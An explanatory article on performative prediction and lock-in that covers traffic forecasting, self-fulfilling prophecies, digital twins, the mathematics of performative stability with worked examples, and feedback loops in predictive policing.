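# Performative lock-in and emergent dysfunction in socio-technical systems that no single actor controls

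## What performative lock-in and emergent dysfunction are

Performative lock-in is a state that is hard to leave and that looks best when judged by data and measures a predictive system has itself produced. Emergent dysfunction is a bad system-wide result that comes from interactions between parts that each work as designed. Both arise in socio-technical systems, where people, organisations, rules and machines produce a result together. In city traffic, for example, drivers, road agencies, speed limits, signals and navigation apps all affect how long it takes to cross town, and none of them determines it alone.

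Road planning shows the loop behind lock-in. A planner forecasts that people will drive more in twenty years, so the road agency adds lanes. The new lanes encourage more driving. Bus services weaken, walking and cycling become less attractive, and people who might have travelled some other way come to depend on a car. The next planner finds that traffic has grown and forecasts more growth. In *Vision Led Planning* (2025), a guide by British planners and academics who argue against road building, Hopkinson, Lodge and colleagues say the error occurs when planners mistake a lack of choice for a demand for cars and enter it as demand in their traffic models, which then indicate a need for more roads.

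Forecasters sometimes assume that a planned road will be built. According to a comment piece in Local Transport Today, *Assumptions underpinning traffic forecasts are self-fulfilling* (2006), the official forecasts used to appraise England's road programme assumed that the Highways Agency would have added 4,032 lane kilometres by 2025. Nobody could therefore use them to compare a future with the programme to one without it.

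The loop does not make such forecasts exact. Across the 1,291 American and European road projects in *The changing accuracy of traffic forecasts*, measured traffic averaged 6 per cent less than forecast, and the average error, in either direction, was 17 per cent. But a road can cause much of the growth in traffic even when traffic falls short of the forecast. A perfect match would not prove that the loop exists either, since people might have driven that much anyway. Testing for the loop means comparing actual traffic with the traffic there would have been if the planner had forecast less and the agency had built less, which traffic counters cannot measure.

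### Predictions that change their own outcome

A performative prediction is one that influences the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a review of the mathematical work on the subject, gives two everyday examples. A video platform's prediction that a visitor will like a video is self-fulfilling, because the platform then displays the video prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. A traffic service's prediction that a route will be quiet is self-defeating, because drivers switch to that route and fill it up.

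A prediction can help cause the outcome it forecasts or help prevent it, depending on how people act on it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) compares a bank with a hospital. The bank's model rates an applicant as likely to default, so the bank charges a higher interest rate, and the higher payments push the borrower into default. The hospital's model rates a patient as likely to return soon after discharge, so staff arrange extra follow-up care, and the patient stays well. The bank's model then looks accurate and the hospital's looks wrong, because the bank used its risk score to protect itself against the outcome while the hospital used its score to try to prevent it.

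The term "self-fulfilling prophecy" comes from sociology. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) describes the fictional Last National Bank, which is solvent in 1932 when a false rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their savings, and the queue alarms other depositors. No bank holds enough cash to repay everyone at once, so the bank fails, making the rumour true. Merton saw a further harm afterwards, when "the prophet will cite the actual course of events as proof" of having been right all along.

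Merton's main subject was race. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions, claiming that they were strikebreakers. Shut out of the unions, and out of work after the First World War, thousands of Black workers took the jobs that employers offered during strikes, which gave the unionists evidence for their claim. Unlike the story of the bank, this example includes a comparison. In industries where unions later admitted Black workers, strikebreaking by them virtually disappeared.

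The historical record gives only limited support to Merton's parable of the bank run. False rumours could damage a bank, but they seldom made it fail unless it was already in poor health. In *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure*, Correia, Luck and Verner (2026) used language models to search old newspapers and compiled a record of 3,984 runs on individual American banks between 1863 and 1934. Most of the runs did not end in failure. Banks in the weakest tenth by financial health failed in 59 per cent of runs, while banks in the strongest tenth seldom failed. The closest match to Merton's parable is a set of 53 runs that newspapers attributed to misinformation or confusion. Only 11 per cent of those ended in failure, and the banks that failed were weak or fraudulent. Banks that survived a run still shrank, with deposits and loans falling by about 7 per cent of their earlier assets, and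 the loss lasted more than four years.

Stories of self-fulfilment are easy to believe, so it helps to test them against the sociologist Michael Biggs's two-part definition in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2011). First, someone's belief must lead to behaviour that makes the belief true, so that a different belief would have brought about a different outcome. Second, at least some of those involved must misread the sequence and think the belief merely reflected how things already were. Driving on the left in Britain meets only the first condition. Each driver keeps left because the others do, but every driver knows that and changes sides on arriving in France.

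Experimenters can sometimes test the causal half directly by telling teachers that certain pupils, in fact chosen at random, have unusual promise, and then comparing those pupils with the rest of the class. In the studies that Biggs reviews, the gain on an IQ test was modest, about a third of a standard deviation under the most favourable conditions. But in ordinary classrooms teachers' expectations are usually accurate, so the effect has fewer occasions to operate than the experiments might suggest, and may explain little of what happens there.

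Understanding lock-in also requires the idea of path dependence, which means that a system's later state depends on early events, including small or accidental ones. Biggs describes an experiment on a music website that showed visitors how often others had downloaded each song. Partway through, the experimenters inverted the ranking, so the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. Downloads followed the false ranking, but over time the very best songs climbed back. The site's history affected later downloads, but its effect weakened, so the site was path-dependent without being locked in.

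### The Governor and the Swarm

The phrase "performative lock-in" comes from a paper about digital twins. A digital twin is a computer model with a continuous link to the thing it models. Sensors on a factory or road network, for example, update the model, and its output guides what operators or machines do next. *The Evolution of Digital Twins from Reactive to Agentic Systems* (San, Rasheed and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a learning loop between the physical thing and its virtual counterpart. *Agentic Digital Twins* (Burr, Enzer and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens as twins become able to act without waiting for a human decision. It sorts possible twins into 27 combinations according to where decisions are made, how closely the twin and its object depend on each other, and how far the model can change itself. Two of these combinations, called the Governor and the Swarm, correspond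 to performative lock-in and emergent dysfunction.

A Governor is a single twin that makes its own decisions, learns from their results, and has become so entangled with its object that it helps define what the object is. In the traffic version, one system controls a city's signals, congestion charges, lane directions and route recommendations. Suppose its designers set it to maximise throughput, the number of vehicles that get through. The system learns to do this well, the city builds sensors and junctions around the measure, residents start to think about travel in the same terms, and throughput improves. If someone then proposes making the city better for walking, the system cannot register the improvement because it has no category for walkability. Burr and colleagues call this state performative lock-in, in which the system "appears optimal by the very metrics it has created". They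 tie it to performative stability, a formal property that a model has when refitting it to the data from its own use returns the same model.

Their example from climate planning does not require such an all-controlling machine. A city commissions a digital twin that models floods but not heat. Officials can then act on flood risk, and they pay less attention to heat. Investment, building permits and insurance assessments follow the flood maps, and each seems to confirm that flooding was the right thing to model. The early choice of what to model, which probably looked like a technical detail, becomes steadily harder to reverse.

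Burr and colleagues concede in a footnote that the supposed lock-in "might actually be a form of optimal steering" if the measures are sophisticated enough and change with circumstances. A city that has settled into a good arrangement and a city trapped in a poor one can both report excellent figures, so telling them apart requires a measure that the system did not produce.

In the Swarm, several twins act on the same roads with no central controller. Each follows fixed rules and does not learn. Burr and colleagues imagine two vehicle manufacturers and a local authority, each running a twin that manages its own fleet. The first manufacturer's twin detects congestion ahead and starts moving its vehicles into another lane. The second manufacturer's twin registers the wave of lane changes as an obstruction and triggers its collision-avoidance routine. The local authority's twin detects unusual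 sideways movement, switches its buses to a defensive mode and slows them. Traffic backs up into a phantom jam, which is a jam with no obstruction at its head. Each routine was reasonable on its own, and checking each twin against its specification would reveal no fault.

The two cases differ in what the system achieves as well as in who runs it. A Governor at least optimises for something, even if it is the wrong thing, and has an operator whom a city council could summon. The Swarm may settle into a pattern that benefits nobody, and an injured passenger would struggle to say whose twin was at fault. One advantage of the Swarm is that its fixed rules can be inspected. Burr and colleagues suggest that a city could set rules for how the twins communicate and coordinate, without taking control of any of them. It is less clear how a twin could detect harmful interactions while running and trace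 them to their source. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026), a review of the field, describes this as an open research question, even when each component has been validated individually.

These traffic cases are illustrations. Nobody has observed the city of the Governor, and the lane-change jam is a thought experiment. Burr and colleagues say that the Swarm is "not hypothetical", but they cite research on networks in which vehicles exchange messages, and they report no measured jam of this kind. They also point to Singapore's road tolls, which adjust to shape the flow of traffic, as an early form of Governor. Tolls that change behaviour still fall short of a city where people can no longer conceive of travel in other terms. The paper supplies a vocabulary and a plausible worry, but the evidence has to come from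 elsewhere. It ends by calling for real-world longitudinal studies, which would follow the dynamics it describes over years.

### Four tests

Caliskan (2026), in *How Performativity Works Across Disciplines*, complains that the word "performative" sometimes seemed to cover everything as it passed from one field to another. "Lock-in" could become just as broad, since almost any long-lived arrangement that somebody dislikes could be called that. Four questions help to decide whether the term applies. A case that fails one of them may still do harm, but it needs a different description and probably a different remedy.

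A performative prediction changes behaviour, which a forecast that nobody sees does not do. In *Performative Power in Science*, van Basshuysen argues that the size of the effect depends on how many people a prediction reaches, whether they accept it, and how relevant it is to them. Good evidence compares what happened with what would have happened under another prediction or none, as the classroom experiments do. In road planning there are two changes in behaviour to test for, because the forecast influences the agency and drivers respond to the road.

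Another question is whether the changed behaviour fed the next prediction. The bank run does not meet this test, because a closed bank generates no further data. The risky loan does, because its default enters the lender's records, and the next model learns from them that applicants of this type default. Such feedback does not require learning, however. The twins in the Swarm follow fixed rules, yet each one responds to road conditions that the others have just created.

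A locked-in state is hard to leave. Long duration is weak evidence of this, because people also keep arrangements that serve them well. A known cost of switching, or a serious attempt to leave that failed, would be stronger evidence. By this standard, the phantom jam is emergent dysfunction without lock-in, as long as it clears when traffic thins. It would be closer to lock-in if jams kept recurring and the manufacturers could not change their rules without recertifying every vehicle.

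People nearly always choose the parts of a system, so the question is whether anyone chose the whole. A minister who approves a bypass may never have considered whether the region should depend on cars. Yet Hopkinson and colleagues themselves attribute the growth in driving partly to national policies that encouraged car use and underfunded the alternatives, so some of the result was a decision. This affects the remedy, because a ministry can reverse its own choice, whereas in the Swarm no single office has authority over all three fleets.

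## One predictor and the people who respond to it

The simplest performative system has one forecaster, one number to forecast, and a public that reacts to the forecast. Economists debated this case long before machine learning. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued that economic theory and statistics alone could never produce reliable forecasts, because people would react to any forecast published with enough authority and so make it wrong. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, who studied prices, and Herbert Simon, who studied election forecasts, replied that a forecaster could allow for the reaction in advance. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner restate their argument using only one idea from calculus.

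A forecaster publishes a number p between 0 and 1, such as the share of voters who will back a candidate. The response function R gives the outcome after publication, R(p). If voters like to join the winning side, R(p) is above p when the candidate is ahead in the forecast and below p when the candidate is behind. The forecast comes true when R(p) = p.

If R is continuous, meaning that the outcome never jumps when the forecast changes slightly, then at least one forecast comes true even though everyone has heard it and reacted to it. The gap R(p) − p is at least zero at p = 0, because no outcome is below 0, and at most zero at p = 1, because no outcome is above 1. Since the gap is also continuous, it must equal zero for some p from 0 to 1, where the outcome matches the forecast. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result for forecasts of several numbers at once.

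The proof shows that such a forecast exists, but not how to find it, whether it is the only one, or whether anybody would want the outcome. The proof also fails when the response jumps. Suppose a flood team acts only when the forecast probability of a flood is at least one half, and always succeeds when it acts. In a season when the river would otherwise flood every week, a forecast below one half leads to a flood and a forecast of one half or more prevents one. No forecast is therefore correct, and a forecaster who always publishes last week's outcome alternates between 1 and 0 and is wrong every week. The mathematics of this case comes from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), the paper that founded the modern theory. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner reused its title for their review. Jumps in the response are common wherever officials use cutoffs. *The Stability of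 Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of schools that offer extra help only to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a set level.

A forecaster can overcome the jump by randomising. Someone who publishes 0.499 in half the weeks and 0.5 in the other half will see a flood in half the weeks. The forecasts then match the outcomes on average, and they pass any check that treats 0.499 and 0.5 as practically equal. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that a known family of learning algorithms can always find such forecasts, however abruptly people respond, provided that the forecasts affect only outcomes and not the recorded characteristics of the people concerned. The forecasts can be right on average both overall and within each of many groups, and the error shrinks in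 proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations. Morgenstern was therefore wrong to deny that accurate public forecasts are possible, though this does not settle whether they are desirable.

### From one forecast to a model

A machine-learning model makes a separate prediction for each person. Here θ stands for the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), x for a person's recorded features and y for the outcome. Using the model can change x or y. In the risky loan example, the bank's use of its model changed y. In an example from *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a family may change x by buying more books after learning that the number of books at home helps to predict a child's success at school.

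The distribution map D gives, for each model θ, the distribution D(θ) of features and outcomes that people will produce while θ is in use. Risk(θ, D(φ)) is the average loss of model θ on the data that arise under model φ. The loss is a penalty for error, such as the squared difference between prediction and outcome.

- Retraining takes the data produced under the current model, D(θₜ), and chooses as the next model the θ that minimises Risk(θ, D(θₜ)).
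- A model θₛ is performatively stable if it minimises Risk(θ, D(θₛ)) over all θ. Retraining then returns the same model.
- A model is performatively optimal if it minimises Risk(θ, D(θ)) over all θ.

To test for stability, the analyst compares models on the same fixed data, whereas testing for optimality requires evaluating each model on the data that its own use would produce.

An example with biased coins, adapted from Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues with numbers added, shows why the answers can differ. Some coins lean towards heads (x = +1) and the others towards tails (x = −1). The model forecasts a probability of heads of ½ + θx, and the true probability is ½ + 0.2x + 0.2θx, so a forecast further from ½ makes the coin more biased. A stable forecast must satisfy θ = 0.2 + 0.2θ, which gives θ = 0.25. For a heads-leaning coin the forecast is then 75 per cent, and the coin lands heads 75 per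 cent of the time. Yet θ = 1/3 has a lower average squared error, 0.183 against 0.188, although it forecasts 83 per cent for coins that land heads only 77 per cent of the time. The exaggeration adds some error but removes more by making the coins easier to predict. An analyst who kept retraining on the resulting data would correct the exaggeration and move θ back towards 0.25, where the average error is higher.

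Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe this as the difference between learning and steering. A model can reduce its loss by fitting present conditions better, which is what statisticians ordinarily mean by learning, or by steering people into conditions that are easier to predict. Retraining optimizes only the fit, but it steers people as a side effect.

### When retraining settles down

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β. Here ε measures how much the data shift when the model changes, β measures how much the gradient of the loss changes when the data shift, and γ is a lower bound on the curvature of the loss.

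- ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model. If the parameters move by a distance d, the distribution of the data moves by at most εd. The unit is the "earth mover's distance", the least average distance over which one would have to carry the probability in one distribution to turn it into the other.
- β is the smoothness of the loss. If a data point moves by a distance d, the slope of the loss with respect to the parameters changes by at most βd.
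- γ is the strong convexity of the loss, or how sharply it curves upwards around its minimum. When γ is large, tilting the loss moves the minimum only a little.

In the paper's simulated credit market, applicants can change some of their features, such as the number of credit lines they hold. Each of these features shifts from x to x − εθ, where θ is the weight the bank's model gives it and ε reflects how easily people can change what the bank records about them.

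The condition comes from comparing two starting models a distance d apart. The data they produce differ by at most εd. This difference changes the gradient of the loss by at most βεd, which moves the best-fitting model by at most βεd/γ. One round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between the two models by no more than ρ = εβ/γ. If ρ is below 1, the distance shrinks every round, and every starting point leads to the same stable model. With ρ = 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance to a thousandth or less. With ρ = 0.9, the same reduction can take 66 rounds.

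Retraining can fail to reach a stable model if any of the assumptions is false. For example, a linear loss has no curvature, so γ is zero, and even a tiny effect of the model on the data can make retraining alternate forever between the two ends of the permitted range. It is easier to guarantee that a stable model exists. If the loss is convex, the parameters lie in a closed and bounded range, and the sensitivity is finite, there is at least one stable model, but there may be several.

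The 2020 paper also shows that when the loss is strongly convex and changes at a rate of at most L as the data change, every stable model lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one. If people react weakly (small ε) and the loss curves sharply (large γ), retraining ends close to the best model available.

### Two outcomes from the same city

The picture changes when the response is stronger. Let p be the share of trips that planners expect people to make by car, and suppose that the city divides its spending between roads and other transport according to that forecast. The share that follows is

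R(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p² / (p² + (1 − p)²).

The curve illustrates a hypothetical city where a fifth of trips go by car whatever the city builds, another fifth never do, and the rest depend on which kind of travel the city has made easier.

Setting R(p) = p and multiplying out gives (p − 0.5)(p² − p + 0.2) = 0, so the forecasts that come true are 0.276, 0.5 and 0.724. All three are performatively stable by the formal definition, since a planner who forecasts any of them observes exactly that share and has no reason to revise. The slope of R gives the factor by which one round of forecasting multiplies a small error. The slope is 0.67 at 0.276 and 0.724, so errors shrink there, but it is 1.2 at 0.5, so errors grow. Only the low-car and high-car states are therefore stable in the everyday sense of returning after a small error.

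Suppose two identical cities start with forecasts ten percentage points apart, and each city's planners then use the latest observed share as their next forecast.

| Round | City that starts at 0.45 | City that starts at 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.450 | 0.550 |
| 5 | 0.388 | 0.612 |
| 10 | 0.314 | 0.686 |
| 20 | 0.277 | 0.723 |

No forecast in either city misses the following outcome by more than 1.6 percentage points, and by round 20 the error has almost vanished. Yet one city ends with 28 per cent of trips by car and the other with 72 per cent. Forecast accuracy therefore gives no reason to prefer one city to the other. Differences between the residents cannot explain the gap either, because they respond to forecasts in exactly the same way in both cities.

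Suppose the high-car city introduces a measure, such as cheaper buses, that lowers the car share by a fixed amount δ whatever the forecast. The outcome is then R(p) − δ. The high-car state survives as long as this lowered curve still meets the diagonal line, where outcome equals forecast, somewhere above 0.5. Before the measure, the curve in that region rises at most 0.0162 above the diagonal, at p = 0.624, so a δ of more than about 0.016 removes the high-car state.

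A push of 0.01 lowers the car share from 72.4 to 68.6 per cent. This drop is larger than the push because the feedback amplifies it, but the share returns to 72.4 per cent when the measure ends. A push of 0.02 eventually lowers the share to about 23 per cent. If the council then withdraws the measure, the share rises only to 27.6 per cent and stays there.

The duration of the push matters as well as its size. With a push of 0.02, the city needs about 31 rounds to bring the share below 50 per cent, where the feedback starts to work in the city's favour. If the council stops after 20 rounds, when the share is still about 60 per cent, it drifts back to 72 per cent. A push of 0.05 brings the share below 50 per cent in six rounds. If each round were a five-year plan, the larger push would take 30 years and the smaller one about 155. An evaluator who studied a small or short-lived scheme of this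 kind would see its benefits disappear and might wrongly conclude that a larger one would fail too.

For squared error, β/γ equals 1, so ρ in this example is the steepest slope of R, which is 1.2, and the convergence condition fails. If the forecast influenced only two-fifths of trips, with R(p) = 0.3 + 0.4p²/(p² + (1 − p)²), the steepest slope would be 0.8. The curve would then cross the diagonal only at 0.5, and both cities would end there.

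In general, when ρ is below 1, every starting point leads to the same place, so early accidents have no lasting effect. The best-known theorem in the field therefore covers only cases in which historical accidents cannot cause lock-in. Path dependence requires stronger feedback or some form of memory, but strong feedback does not guarantee it. The flood forecasts, for example, have strong feedback but no stable point.

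The basic theory leaves out memory. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that the environment in the standard set-up reacts to each model as if no other had ever been used. Farina and Perdomo describe an extension, which they credit to Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, where each period's data combine the response to the current model, with weight α, and the previous period's data, with weight 1 − α. The influence of past data fades in this extension. If α is 0.1 and the model stays the same, the original data make up less than a tenth of the mix after 22 periods. But if a mistaken forecast leads a city to build a motorway, drivers go on using it after the forecaster has corrected the mistake, so even weak feedback can have a permanent effect.

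### Optimal settings mistaken for stable ones

Burr and colleagues illustrate lock-in with a toy traffic model. The parameter θ sets how aggressively a navigation system reroutes drivers. At 0, everyone keeps to habitual routes, and at 1, the system routes each driver to minimise their journey time. As θ rises, the average journey becomes shorter, but journey times become more uneven. For each setting, Burr and colleagues calculate a social cost from the average and spread of the resulting journey times, and this cost is lowest near θ = 0.3. They call this the performatively stable point, but that label needs correcting.

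The setting of 0.3 is performatively optimal by definition, because every setting was judged on the traffic it would itself produce. To test whether it is also stable, an analyst would hold traffic in the pattern it takes at 0.3 and check whether another setting would do better on that traffic. The cost function can't be used for this test because it depends only on journey times, and once those are fixed, every setting scores the same. A fuller model would have to include how the operator updates the system. An operator who took the traffic at 0.3 as given might notice quiet side streets, conclude that more rerouting would save time, and raise the setting. The optimum would then be unstable, like the best forecast for the coins, which retraining spoiled.

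Their formula for the Governor, the single system that runs a city's traffic, has the same form. It minimises Risk(θ, D(θ)), and a system that succeeded in this would have found the best state by its own measure. If residents were still badly off, the fault would lie in the measure. When a system is stable but not optimal, another state would score better even by the existing measure, but nothing in the system's data points to it. Both systems look good by their own figures, but they need different repairs. Adding walkability to the Governor's objective would change what it aims for. In the high-car city, planners would still need a push of more than 0.016 to get the city out of its current state, whatever objective they adopted.

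### Strong feedback and mixtures of models

Finding the stable points of the car-share curve took a line of algebra because the forecast was a single number. With many parameters, the search can become intractable. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that once ρ rises above 1, finding even an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete. Problems in the class PPAD always have a solution, but nobody knows an efficient general method for finding one. The best-known example is finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. Finding a stable model remains this hard even when the loss is an ordinary squared error and the data shift linearly with the parameters.

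The change at ρ = 1 is abrupt. When ρ is slightly above 1, efficient methods still work if the analyst accepts a rough enough answer, but the more precise the answer must be, the closer ρ must be to 1. Anagnostides and colleagues showed that beyond this range, any method that learns by refitting models may need exponentially many refits. An analyst could try to bring ρ back below 1 by adding a penalty on large parameters, which increases γ, but Anagnostides and colleagues warn that this can eliminate the equilibria worth finding. Finding an optimal model instead is also hard in general.

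These worst-case results undermine the idea that a strongly performative system will reach equilibrium if its operators just keep retraining. It may instead keep changing indefinitely, which is a separate problem from lock-in. The results do not show that any actual bank or transport agency faces a hard case.

Farina and Perdomo avoid the difficulty by using a mixture of models instead of a single one. They run a "no-regret" algorithm, whose average loss over a long enough run comes as close as desired to that of the best fixed model chosen in hindsight on the same data. The operator keeps every model the algorithm produces and draws one at random for each prediction. Farina and Perdomo proved that this mixture is approximately stable, meaning that no single model would have done better on average on the data the mixture generates, except by a margin that shrinks as the run gets longer. The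 proof needs no assumption about how people respond, because no-regret algorithms keep their guarantee even against an opponent who sees each model before choosing the data. The proof also covers several predictors sharing one system.

In the flood example, this method means that the forecaster publishes the average of all outcomes so far instead of last week's outcome. After a first forecast of 0, the forecasts run 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and gradually approach one half, which is also the optimum. Averaging over the whole history damps the oscillation, which would continue for ever if the forecaster retrained on only the latest data.

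Farina and Perdomo (2026) show in a companion paper, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, that this result requires a convex loss, which excludes most neural networks. They construct a non-convex loss for which every mixture falls short of stability by at least a quarter. Even with a convex loss, the shortfall may approach zero without reaching it.

The same paper reduces the number of models that an operator has to try out in public. That number grows roughly with the number of parameters times the logarithm of the desired precision. The reduction matters to a platform that can collect hundreds of thousands of records a day but can release a new model only a few dozen times a year. When ρ is at most 1, averaging the parameters of the mixture yields a single stable model, so the operator needs to randomise only when feedback is strong.

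### Safeguard or trap

These authors disagree about whether stability is desirable. Farina and Perdomo value it because it "prevents a runaway feedback loop" in which developers fit a model, shift the data by using it, and have to refit it endlessly. Burr and colleagues regard the same property as the mechanism of "self-validating lock-in". Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable point to an echo chamber, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs.

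Part of the dispute is over what "runaway" means. Farina and Perdomo's theorem limits how much better another model could have done on the data that arose, but not how far people's behaviour moves. In the city that began with a forecast of 0.55, forecasts and car use pushed each other up until the car share had risen by 17 percentage points. A resident might call that a runaway loop, but in the theory it counts as successful convergence. Stability protects the operator from endless retraining, but it does not necessarily benefit the public.

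Perdomo proved that stable forecasts can be as far from optimal as possible. Forecasts are perfectly calibrated if events forecast at 70 per cent happen 70 per cent of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Such forecasts can therefore be stable, yet have the largest error of any forecasts when each set is judged on the data it would produce. Suppose, as an invented example, that pupils who hear that their chance of passing an exam is above one half always work and pass, those who hear a lower figure always give up and fail, and those who hear exactly one half pass or fail at random. If a school tells every pupil "one half", half of them will pass. The forecasts are calibrated, and no analysis of the school's records could improve on them, yet their average squared error of 0.25 is the worst possible. Telling everyone that they will pass would be perfectly accurate, but so would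 telling everyone that they will fail, so forecasts can be optimal under this measure of error and still lead to a bad outcome for pupils.

Farina and Perdomo concede that stable solutions can be the worst ones, and they list as an open problem the conditions under which stable and optimal solutions coincide. The 2020 bound partly answers this for weak feedback, where there is only one stable point and it lies near the optimum. There is little reason to call that point a trap unless the loss measures the wrong thing. For strong feedback, Burr and colleagues have the stronger argument, but stability alone does not establish what they fear, because a state can be stable by definition and still be easy to leave. In the car-share example, the forecast of 0.5 is formally stable, but the slightest error moves the system away from it.

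Stability is also much easier to check than optimality. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that checking whether a model is stable requires only the data it has produced, whereas checking whether it is optimal requires comparing it with every other model on data that nobody has yet observed. If planners in the high-car city tested a forecast of 45 per cent against their own records, they would find that it missed by 27 percentage points. If they published the forecast and the city built accordingly, it would miss by less than one percentage point.

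## How a prediction shapes the records it is checked against

The forecast in the car-share example changed how people travelled, but the city still counted every trip. Many organisations have records only of the cases in which they acted. A lender never learns whether an applicant it turned away would have repaid, and police discover few drug offences on streets they do not patrol. When a prediction guides such action, it also affects which records exist to check it against, and the missing records may be the ones that would have contradicted it.

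A prediction can change the records it is checked against even if it doesn't change the people it is about. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, give the example of a teacher who hears that a pupil will do well. The teacher may set harder exercises, from which the pupil learns more, or may mark the pupil's essays more generously. Either way the pupil gets a high mark and the prediction comes true, but generous marking raises the mark without the pupil learning more.

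### Two districts and one officer

Place-based predictive policing software forecasts where crime will occur so that police can send patrols there. A crime can enter police records when a resident reports it or an officer on patrol discovers it. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) begins with a model in which officers' discoveries are the only source of data.

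An urn holds red balls for district A and black balls for district B. Each day a police officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the matching district. If the officer discovers a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour. The share of red balls is therefore both the department's estimate of A's share of crime and the probability that the officer will patrol A the next day. Ensign and colleagues call an allocation correct when each district's share of patrols matches its share of crime.

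Suppose a visit to either district is equally likely to turn up a crime. An officer who spends 70 per cent of days in A will then make about 70 per cent of all discoveries there, so the records will seem to justify the existing split. Any split can persist in this way, and early luck determines which one does. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, the long-run share of patrols in A is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. Larger starting counts reduce the role of chance but preserve old imbalances. An urn that starts with 200 red balls and 100 black ones will settle near two-thirds red, even though the districts are identical. Choosing the district by a fair coin toss each morning would eventually reveal that they have the same discovery rate.

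The long-run result is more extreme when the rates are unequal. If a visit turns up a crime 10 per cent of the time in A and 11 per cent in B, the share of patrols going to B is certain to approach 100 per cent. However patrols are split, B produces slightly more than its share of the recorded crimes, so the next split favours B a little more.

The theorem, however, describes a limit that can take very long to approach. If one ignores chance, the number of black balls grows in proportion to the number of red balls raised to the power 1.1, the ratio of the two rates. Starting from ten balls of each colour, B's share reaches 60 per cent after about 1,400 discoveries, which would take one officer about 37 years. It reaches 90 per cent only after hundreds of billions. When the rates are this close, early luck matters more than which area dominates in the limit, over any period that a police department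 could plan for.

The drift is much faster when the rates differ more and the software discards old data. Ensign and colleagues simulated two Oakland districts with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, and gave each ball a 1 per cent chance of being removed every day. The busier district should have received 56.7 per cent of patrols, but within 1,000 simulated days it was receiving practically all of them.

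A police department can correct its crime records for uneven patrols by discarding discoveries in proportion to how often police visit each district. Suppose an officer spends 90 days in district A and 10 in district B, and finds a crime on one visit in ten in both. The raw records show nine crimes in A and one in B. If the department discards 90 per cent of the records from A and 10 per cent of those from B, an average of 0.9 remains for each district, which correctly indicates equal rates. Weighting each discovery by the inverse of the patrol frequency would also correct the records, without discarding any. Both districts must receive some patrols, because weighting cannot correct for a district with no records.

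A department can apply this filter without changing its software. Ensign and colleagues tested it on the published algorithm of PredPol, a commercial system used by police in Los Angeles and other American cities. The algorithm raises an area's predicted crime rate after each recorded crime, then lets the increase fade. Over 300 simulated years, the unfiltered forecasts varied greatly from run to run, while the filtered ones fluctuated considerably around the correct ratio.

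Reports from residents weaken the loop, since people can call the police from a district that has no patrols. Ensign and colleagues stress that reports do not remove the error entirely. Their formula also gives the size of what remains, which turns out to depend heavily on the weight that reports carry. For the districts with rates of 10 and 11 per cent, it gives these long-run results:

| Weight on residents' reports | Share of patrols in district B |
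|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 10% | 62% |
| 50% | 53.6% |
| 100% (the correct share) | 52.4% |

A modest amount of independent data thus prevents most of the runaway if residents of both districts report crime equally often, but they may not. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues, who used only crimes that victims reported. The software predicted too few hotspots in districts where victims seldom went to the police, whatever the true crime rate. Patrols did not affect the data in that simulation, so the error came entirely from differences in how often victims reported crime.

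### Oakland and Los Angeles

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) compared Oakland's police records with an independent estimate of drug use, which they built from a national health survey and a synthetic population matching the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but drug arrests were about 200 times as frequent in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere. Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents with patrols at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

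That result involves no feedback, because the records stayed the same whatever the algorithm recommended. It shows that the algorithm reproduces an imbalance already in its data. To add feedback, Lum and Isaac ran a second simulation in which police observed 20 per cent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and the algorithm used the extra crimes in the next day's forecast. The predicted gap between targeted and untargeted areas then widened. The 20 per cent was an assumption, so the simulation shows what would follow if patrols discovered that much more crime, but not how much more they discover in practice.

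No police force acted on these forecasts. The Markup (2021) pointed out that the study used none of PredPol's actual predictions, and the company told Mic that it avoided drug crime because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, a reply to critics, argues that the study used drug crime for convenience, since health surveys provide something to compare it with. On this view, all police data have uneven coverage, whether from arrests or from residents' calls. That is probably right about bias in general, but the table above suggests that a feedback loop depends on the source of the records.

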